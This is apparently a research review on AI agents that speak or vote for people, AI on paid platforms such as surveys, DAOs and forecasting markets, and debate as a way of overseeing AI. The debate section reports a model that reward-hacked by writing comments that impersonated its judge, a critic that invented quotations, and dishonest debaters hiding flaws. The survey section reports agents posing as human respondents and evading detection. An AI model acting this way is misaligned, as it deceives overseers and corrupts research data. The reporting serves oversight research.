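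One participant supported a compulsory wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model wrote a criticism in this participant's name that included both views, while the untrained version wrote one that cast doubt on whether the tax was needed at all. Across the test sessions, criticisms from untrained models led to final statements with clearly worse payoffs, while those from trained models reduced payoffs little or not at all.

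This evidence is encouraging, but the task was easier than Habermolt's. The models were given each participant's opinion on the question and only had to predict the reaction to a draft. A Habermolt agent acting alone must also infer the opinion from a memory that may not mention the topic. Jarrett and colleagues also estimated payoffs with another model instead of asking the participants, and they present their representatives as tools for simulation, not as replacements for people in real decisions.

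Another weakness of judging agents by outcomes is that the mediator tended to disregard criticisms at odds with the rest. When only one person's criticism came from a model, a language model's comparison of the final statements showed little difference between good and bad representatives. An agent can thus appear faithful because the mediator ignores its criticism, which is a problem for users with unusual views.

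A more direct test would be to ask people and their agents the same questions separately. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* planned to do this with a survey, and to have the agents trade surplus solar power on their users' behalf in a simulation.

### People's reactions to agents that argue for them

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities with 746 people in the US. In one, participants joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Every participant did all three, in random order and on randomly chosen topics.

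| | Took part directly | Agent took part | Single AI decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–10) | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Change in the person's own budget | 15.4 points | 13.9 points | |

Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues liked having an agent better than leaving everything to one AI, but how much better depends on the measure. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one of their three satisfaction measures. Their effect sizes for the other two imply 58% for the direct comparison in the table and 40% for ratings that participants gave during the process.

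Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but some felt that they had lost control, and one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled". Nobody in the study talked with other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly.

A separate experiment with simulated people examined what gives an agent influence. It measured the overlap between the budget a simulated person wanted and the one the group adopted. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the overlap is 80 points because a fifth of the money has moved.

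Across 5,947 discussions, agents gained influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their user's preferences in numbers. Honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, possibly because theirs were the last messages before another AI redrafted the policy at the end of each round. Agents using Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than those using the other four models, and agents using Mistral Large gained less. With so many discussions, even small effects would be statistically significant, so these findings are better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its importance.

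Users who learn of such effects have a reason to coach their agents. If only some know to ask for longer messages, their views count for more, but if everyone asks, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion just gets longer. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies a related problem in theory: how people choose what to reveal to an AI that will represent them. Low and Duys also warn that a user could push their agent towards a more extreme position or send in several agents. Limiting agents to one per verified owner would address only the second tactic.

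The first experiment by Anthis and colleagues, with 1,000 simulated discussions, is relevant to Habermolt's bland statements. Agents had to write a policy on AI swarms in their own words, and they reached agreement at the earliest point the rules allowed. The researchers switched to budgets because money given to one priority has to come from another. A platform that wants to find out where its users disagree might use budgets too, since agents with different priorities can all endorse a general sentence.

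### Giving absent people a voice

Supporters of delegation compare it with what usually happens to people who do not take part. Low and Duys give the examples of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase and an online community rewriting its rules. Most of the people affected are absent and learn the result afterwards. Nobody will convene a citizens' assembly for such a small decision, so the alternative to an imperfect agent is having no voice at all.

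That is a good argument when the agent knows its user's view. Otherwise, abstaining is better, because a made-up opinion misleads the group and makes it look as if the absent person was consulted. Habermolt instructs agents to admit when they have no clear position. Whether they do so often enough matters more than how well they write.

Anthis and colleagues also see uses for agents in technical subjects that would take participants a long time to learn, and in policies that depend on information companies or governments cannot share. But if users may not see the information their agent relied on, they cannot judge whether it argued well for them, and the option to correct it is of little use.

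The main objection is that deliberation is supposed to change people. In the tradition of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher Habermolt is named after, people test their reasons against those of others and sometimes revise them. An agent that argues from a fixed memory can present its user's view, but the user does not hear the replies. At the Seoul workshop, participants heard that citizens' assemblies work because members reflect, listen and change their minds, and some concluded that AI should improve this process instead of simulating a larger crowd. Low and Duys accept much of the objection, and add that people who always send an agent could lose the skill of arguing things through.

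The budget changes in the study by Anthis and colleagues are the closest thing to a test. People who took part directly changed their own allocation by 15.4 points on average, and people with an agent changed theirs by 13.9. The difference is statistically reliable but small, which suggests that people can reconsider a view without doing the arguing themselves. However, some of the change in both groups may be noise, since few people would give exactly the same four percentages twice. The participants had also just answered an interviewer's questions, and comments like the one about the steamrolled agent indicate that they followed the deliberation, whereas Habermolt users can miss all of it. The study therefore supports delegation in which people watch their agents at work, but provides little evidence about agents that act unnoticed.

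Low and Duys acknowledge that accurately predicting someone's vote does not give an agent permission to cast it. A YouCongress user who picks five delegates has at least deliberately chosen whom to trust. A user who signs up for a heartbeat gives vaguer consent, because they agree to positions on questions that nobody has asked yet.

A platform could keep these agents without giving their opinions the same authority as their users' own. It could publish each result twice, once with only the opinions that users wrote or confirmed and once with all the autonomous opinions included. If the two results differed, the absent users' agents would have changed the outcome, and the platform could ask those users for their own opinions.

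## Platforms where votes and opinions earn money

Paying for votes and opinions is one way to give people who delegate to AI agents more to gain or lose, but it also gives them a reason to run more agents. Whether those agents then reduce what people earn depends on what the platform pays for.

| What earns money | Example | How AI agents can lower people's income |
|---|---|---|
| Points, which set each user's share of a fixed pool | A forum that splits $10,000 a month among its users | Each point an agent wins makes every other point worth less |
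| Completed answers | A survey that pays $1 per respondent | Agents take places that people would have filled |
| Accurate predictions | A forecasting tournament or betting market | Agents that predict better win the prizes and the bets |
| Tokens that carry votes and can rise in price | An organisation run by its token holders | Agents' votes lead to decisions that lower the price |

### Sharing a fixed pool

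Suppose a forum pays out the same sum every month and divides it by points, which users collect when others vote for their contributions. One person's income is then

income = *P* × *h* / (*H* + *A*)

where *P* is the pool, *h* is that person's points, *H* is the points of all people together and *A* is the points of all AI agents. With a pool of $10,000, someone who has 10 of the 1,000 human points earns $100 if there are no agents. Once agents have also collected 1,000 points, the same work earns $50.

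| | Pool | Human points | AI points | Income from 10 points | Income of all people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Agents join | $10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Agents join and the pool doubles | $20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Agents join and some people leave | $10,000 | 600 | 1,000 | $62.50 | $3,750 |

A growing pool makes up for the loss only if it grows at least as fast as the total number of points. Here each AI point would have to bring in another $10, the average value of a human point before. That could happen if the agents' posts attract new readers and advertisers, but not if they mostly repeat what was already on the forum.

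Average income can be misleading. In the last row, people who stay earn more than they would if nobody had left, but people as a group earn less.

The money that people lose goes to the agents' owners, who may be users of the same forum. The first user to run an agent that collects 10 points would earn about $198 instead of $100. If every user ran one, each would earn $100 again, minus the cost of running the agent. A user who refused while all the others ran agents would earn about $50. Volunteers who write Community Notes don't face this pressure to run agents, because they lose no income when an AI writes more notes.

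A platform can prevent this by ignoring points earned by AI when it divides the money. The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and AI, seems to do this. Its human participants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Votes that affect token prices

Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) vote with digital tokens, usually one vote per token. Many DAOs run financial services such as lending or currency exchange, and programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) carry out their decisions. A member with 2,000 tokens worth $5 each gains $500 if a decision raises the token price by 5%, however they voted.

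When votes are counted by token, splitting 1,000 tokens among ten accounts gives their owner no extra votes, so the fake accounts that distort Reddit-style tallies don't help. But people with more money can buy more votes, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that delegation can concentrate power further by creating "voting whales".

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) note in *DAO-AI* that a few large token holders often dominate DAO votes and that turnout is frequently well below 10% of eligible members. An agent that votes for absent members could therefore become very powerful. Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens and the owners of 800,000 vote. If the owners of a tenth of the other 9.2 million let the same agent vote for them, it casts 920,000 votes and outvotes everyone else combined. Several agents built on one model could have a similar effect, because they would tend to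 make the same errors.

In the final stage of the scheme proposed in *QOC DAO* (2025), AI agents simulate the organisation's stakeholder groups and score each proposal, and the DAO adopts the result without human approval.

#### How an AI would have voted

Capponi and colleagues simulated how an AI would have voted on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. For each one, software collected the proposal's text, the forum discussion, the course of the vote and data on how markets had responded to similar decisions. GPT-4o mini then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth.

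The AI's choice matched the actual result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. On average, 91% of the voting tokens backed the option it chose. Capponi and colleagues conclude that such an agent could stand in for the average voter.

The 91% is much less impressive than it sounds, because the winning option had 94% of the voting tokens on average. An agent that always picked the winning option would have scored only 94%. Most of the proposals were two-way votes on whether to make a change, and the AI agreed with the result on 99% of those. An agent that approved every change might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

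The AI did much worse on the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting tokens:

| Proposals | Number | AI matched the result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,382 | 92.5% |
| Winner had at most 60% | 156 | 54.2% |
| Of these, two-way votes | 118 | 58.1% |
| Of these, votes with more options | 38 | 42.1% |

For the two-way votes, the 95% interval is about 49% to 67%, so the AI may have done no better than chance. Some of these votes may not have been close. The winning option had only 37% of the tokens on average, which is hard to explain because most votes had two main options. Some proposals may have won a majority but failed because too few tokens were used to vote.

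The AI's lead over human voters also depends on the averaging method. The human figure of 76.6% is an average over people who had voted at least five times. The study's breakdown by type of proposal implies a human average of about 88%, which would cut the AI's lead from 16 percentage points to about 4.

The agent could see the running vote count, but it still matched 91.7% of results without the count or the discussion. However, the votes had already taken place, so it may have known some results from its training data.

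#### Whether its choices paid off

Token holders would care more about whether the AI's choices made them money. The researchers checked how often the token's price rose around each vote. They report a range of 46% to 52% for decisions the AI endorsed and 46% to 48% for decisions the DAOs made. The AI's range leaves out one small group, proposals with several options that did not call for a change, where the figure was 32%. Weighting all four groups by their number of proposals gives about 47% for the AI and 46% for the DAOs. The results for the amount of money deposited in each service were just as close to 50%.

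Capponi and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that the AI's choices are economically sound. The figures provide little support for that, because the AI and the DAOs chose the same option so often that their results could hardly differ. A better test would look only at proposals on which the two disagreed, and would need to estimate how the price would have moved under the other decision.

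An agent that maximises growth also doesn't represent every holder, since some may prefer a payout now. On the 156 proposals with weak majorities, an average of 67% of voters but only 45% of tokens backed the AI's choice. An agent like this might side with many small holders against a few large ones. The simulated votes didn't affect the value of anyone's tokens, so the study is not evidence about earnings.

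### AI respondents in paid surveys

Many online surveys pay a small fee for each completed response. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that could complete surveys while posing as a person. Westwood argues in the abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. The agent evaded nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 fake responses costing five cents each would have been enough to change the predicted winner.

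Few fake responses would be needed to reverse the polls because the polls were close. If one candidate leads by 15 people in a poll of 1,500, 16 fake responses for the other candidate reverse the result. People could write those responses too, but AI makes them cheaper.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent that can finish one survey may not be able to keep an account on a survey platform for months without being caught. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. *PNAS* rejected their reply. One co-author works for Prolific, which recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise the company. They are still right to distinguish what an agent can do from how often agents do it.

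#### How common they are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They ran the same survey on seven platforms and with 211 people they watched in person, then counted how many respondents failed at least one of five checks for AI.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one check |
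|---|---|---|
| People in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The in-person group shows how often real people fail the checks. Prolific's rate was not statistically different from that group's. People at home may paste text or look up an answer, which the people in the room were less likely to do, so the table shows suspected AI use, not a count of agents.

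A study funded by Prolific found much less AI. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were poor enough to suggest older scripted bots. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot test its detection tool. The study also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so it probably underestimates the problem for less selective researchers.

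In both studies, Mechanical Turk had by far the worst problem. Zhang and colleagues note that it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026 but do not say why.

In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found that several of 39 participants recruited through Prolific had machine-like reaction times, but could not independently confirm that any of them were bots.

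#### People who use AI to answer

Many respondents use AI for only part of a survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove they used AI, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use at nearly a third in paid tasks that involve a lot of writing.

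People can also cheat without AI. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research that uncovered a global trade in survey accounts. Some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and were filling in surveys for money.

Suspected AI responses can change a survey's results, regardless of who submits them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Removing the suspected AI responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of the removed answers may have been sincere, since people who use AI for surveys presumably see less wrong with it.

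#### Who gets the fee

Most surveys have a limited number of places, so AI respondents can reduce people's total earnings without lowering the fee for each answer. If a survey offers 1,000 places at $1 each and agents fill 100 of them, people earn $900 instead of $1,000. If the researchers detect the agents, refuse to pay them and reopen the places, people earn the remaining $100.

Whether an agent makes a profit on paid surveys depends on what it costs to run. Westwood reports a cost of five cents, so an agent paid $1 makes 95 cents. Zhang and colleagues' checks caught every agent whose designer did not know what the checks were, except some that had help from a person. One agent whose designer knew the checks in full was never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey, so it lost more than $5 each time.

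Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too expensive to earn money from surveys. That should reassure researchers who worry mainly about people looking for easy income, but someone who wants to change the result of a political poll can afford to lose money on each response. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324. That person would still need inside knowledge of the poll's checks and enough accounts that the platform trusts.

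### Payment for posts

Until January 2026, outside apps paid X users in crypto tokens for posting about crypto projects, a business known as "information finance" or InfoFi. Social Media Today describes groups whose members earned tokens and perks for amplifying a project's messages. One of the apps, Kaito, ranked users on leaderboards, so an AI-written post could cost a person money by pushing them down the ranking.

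On 15 January, X cut off access for InfoFi apps, which reward users for posting. *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi* (The Block, 2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". The analytics firm CryptoQuant had counted 7.75 million crypto posts by bots on 9 January, a rise of 1,224% that it attributed to InfoFi. But the token of Kaito, one of these apps, had peaked almost a year earlier, so the rewards alone can't explain a jump on one particular day.

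The ban ended the payments for people as well as bots. Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that Kaito closed its rewards programme, whose online community had 157,000 members, and that Kaito's token fell by 15%. Any earnings kept in that token lost value. None of these reports gives the members' income before the ban or estimates how much of it went to bots.

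Automated replies continued, and in July X removed another 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). In the same month, X began using Grok to find accounts that fish for replies and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). X still pays people for posts, and *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes changes to how it pays people in its "Original Content Rewards" programme. X has therefore removed one reason to automate posts. Its own payments are still a reason to do so, although it can now refuse to pay accounts that break its rules.

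### AI in forecasting tournaments

On forecasting platforms, people estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcome is known. Paying for accuracy should discourage careless posting, because an agent that submits thousands of bad forecasts earns nothing. But people can earn less if agents forecast more accurately than they do.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that people still forecast better than AI. It projected that AI could overtake the Metaculus community by April and the platform's professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus ran separate tournaments for bots, with $175,000 in prizes a year.

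On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. If AI was indeed excluded from the $5,000 human prize pool, human entrants lost status but no prize money.

One result does not settle whether AI or human forecasters are better. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition results. It also cites research that found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on another set of questions. Many top forecasters already use AI to find information, so the human scores partly reflect AI's help.

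#### Betting against AI

On prediction markets, traders bet against one another, so nobody can set aside a separate pool for human winners. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the price is 50 cents but the true chance is 60%. The buyer makes an average of 10 cents per contract, and the seller loses the same amount. More accurate traders take money from less accurate ones, while anyone who uses the price as a forecast benefits when it becomes more accurate.

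FutureSearch, the company behind the Cup's fifth-placed AI, started with $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi in June and had gained 6% by September, or about $6,000, which is more than the Cup's whole human prize pool. A co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what AI traders usually earn.

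Other traders must have lost the money he won, but they could have been hedge funds or other bots. His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects that AI will soon dominate these markets and that it will then be too late for ordinary people to profit. Veselovsky offers no measurement of their losses, and he benefits if people believe his prediction because he sells AI forecasts. Ordinary traders may also have been losing to professionals before AI arrived.

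An AI that forecasts well may still vote badly in a DAO, because voters there need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the token's price if a proposal passes. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The article predicts gradual improvement, and new tests are under way.

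### What is known about people's earnings

No published study appears to estimate the causal effect of AI agents on human earnings on any of these platforms. Hindustan Times reports one payout to people, $5,000 from the Metaculus Cup, but doesn't compare it with payouts from a Cup without AI. The gains on Kalshi went to people and companies that use AI, and nobody has traced who lost the money. Zhang and colleagues counted suspicious respondents but didn't measure the income that other people missed out on. The reports about X imply that bots competed for rewards but don't include how much they won.

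A registered experiment, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, is due to end in December 2026. It will test how survey fees and bonuses affect the use of bots and language models, rather than how AI affects people's pay.

A survey platform could test whether strict AI screening raises verified people's earnings by randomly assigning some surveys to it and others to the usual checks. The comparison would have to include people whom strict screening wrongly rejects. If 2.4% of honest respondents fail the screening and lose their fee, as the in-person results suggest, they lose a total of $24 for every 1,000 surveys at $1 each. Honest respondents would earn more overall only if the screening also freed more than 24 of those 1,000 places from agents.

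## Debate as a method of overseeing AI

Forecasting tournaments can reward accuracy because the outcomes eventually become known. People who train AI systems often have no such check. In one common method, raters score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, training rewards both. For example, if a rater approves 5,000 lines of code without noticing a serious error, training can make similar errors more likely. This risk grows as models surpass their raters in knowledge.

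*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that people can do themselves, tasks that they can only check, and tasks that they can't even check without help. For example, few people can do a backflip, but anyone can see whether a robot has done one. To notice a subtle flaw in a long answer, however, people need someone to point it out, and the paper proposes that a second AI system do this.

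### The procedure

In its simplest form, a debate has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both better at winning.

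Both debaters can be copies of one model, so that neither is much stronger than the other. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test. If the claim holds for a given judge and type of question, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training should favour honesty.

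*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first debater defends the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can now look up the installed version and decide the debate without understanding the rest of the code.

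The dispute narrows like this only if debaters have to stick to a line of argument, so a debater who drops a disputed point and starts on a new one should lose. Human debates rarely work that way, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find the rule unnatural.

### What the theory shows

The judge of a debate may need to check only a small part of an argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in turn. They can repeat this until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

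| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice is claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it equals 9 × 11. For a range up to a million, 20 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the person with a simple program *H* that accepts or rejects a claim. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can win on question *q* if

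there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = accept

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question the debate can settle. With enough rounds, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time (the class PSPACE). Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers have a proof that is quick to check (NP).

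The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list reasons real debates could fail. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Many decisions require weighing several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Training could also alternate between honesty and lying if honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies and lying wins again.

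### Arguments that hide their flaw

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of the range contained her error. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater might argue that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none between X and the number itself. At least one of those statements is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to factor large numbers of this kind.

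An honest debater can insist that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the opponent can also only guess where the mistake is. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem arose on its own in earlier experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way debate could fail.

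*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution that lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but the debaters have to write out their whole argument. In the software example, the author would have to explain every part of the code in advance, which loses much of the advantage of focusing on one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose giving the debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong, and Bob wins.

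The drawback is that some sound arguments also lose. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 independent claims to be true and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. The whole argument has a 37% chance of being right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and Alice would struggle to prove that 99.9% is too low. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if she can find an argument that small changes in the estimates would not overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. Their July 2026 revision corrects a definition error in an early version of their main theorem. The proof takes the judge's answers to simple questions as given, so it can't show how well people would judge real debates.

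### Early experiments and the consultancy baseline

The 2018 paper included a small experiment that used no language. Two programs, one required to tell the truth and the other to lie, argued about which digit an image showed. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, partly because the judge now chose between two digits instead of ten. When the judge could still choose any of the ten and the lying program did not have to commit to one, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

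Many later experiments also hid information from the judge, who saw only short quotes from a long text that the debaters could read. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters had been optimised for persuasiveness. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to debate copies of themselves also raised judges' accuracy.

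The results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others had weak models judge stronger ones and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Finding evidence is useful, but someone overseeing a very capable AI may have all the documents and still not understand them.

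Many of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can often ask it questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary training, where a person rates what one model presents. Judges get information and arguments from an AI in both debate and consultancy, but only debate adds an opponent, so the comparison shows whether the opponent helps the judge. Like consultancy, the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had no opponent to challenge false claims.

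Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. Researchers usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right only half the time. A real model would presumably choose the correct answer more often than that. Elasky and colleagues therefore let their consultant defend the answer it had worked out itself.

### Weaker models as judges

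People can't read enough debates to train a large model, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps such a judge decide which answers deserve a reward. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column below shows macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

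| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
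| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

A stronger debater does not guarantee that debate will help. The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but debate helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain for the first pair also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

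Where debate worked, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake. But removing the later rounds made no measurable difference. Judges benefited from one independent critique, whereas the theory of debate relies on many rounds to narrow the dispute.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. One Gemini model learned both to write solutions to competition-style maths problems and to criticise them. A smaller Gemini model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers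 used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, but it stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

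Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, and they have a good case. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only after the team limited the critic's objections to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short verdicts, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. The team instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned a higher reward.

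In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself. This casts doubt on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, since a debater who knows the truth still has to convince the judge.

### Human judges who already have an opinion

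People often come to a debate with a view of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. The judges said whether a claim was true before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. They could ask questions, and the AI systems cited sources.

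The session counts that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to separate consultants who argued for the right answer from those who argued for the wrong one:

| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

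Judges tended to follow a consultant whichever side it took. An honest consultant was more useful than a debate, but a dishonest one did more harm than an honest one did good. If judges always reacted this way, consultancy would work better than debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most valuable when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, which is the situation oversight is meant for.

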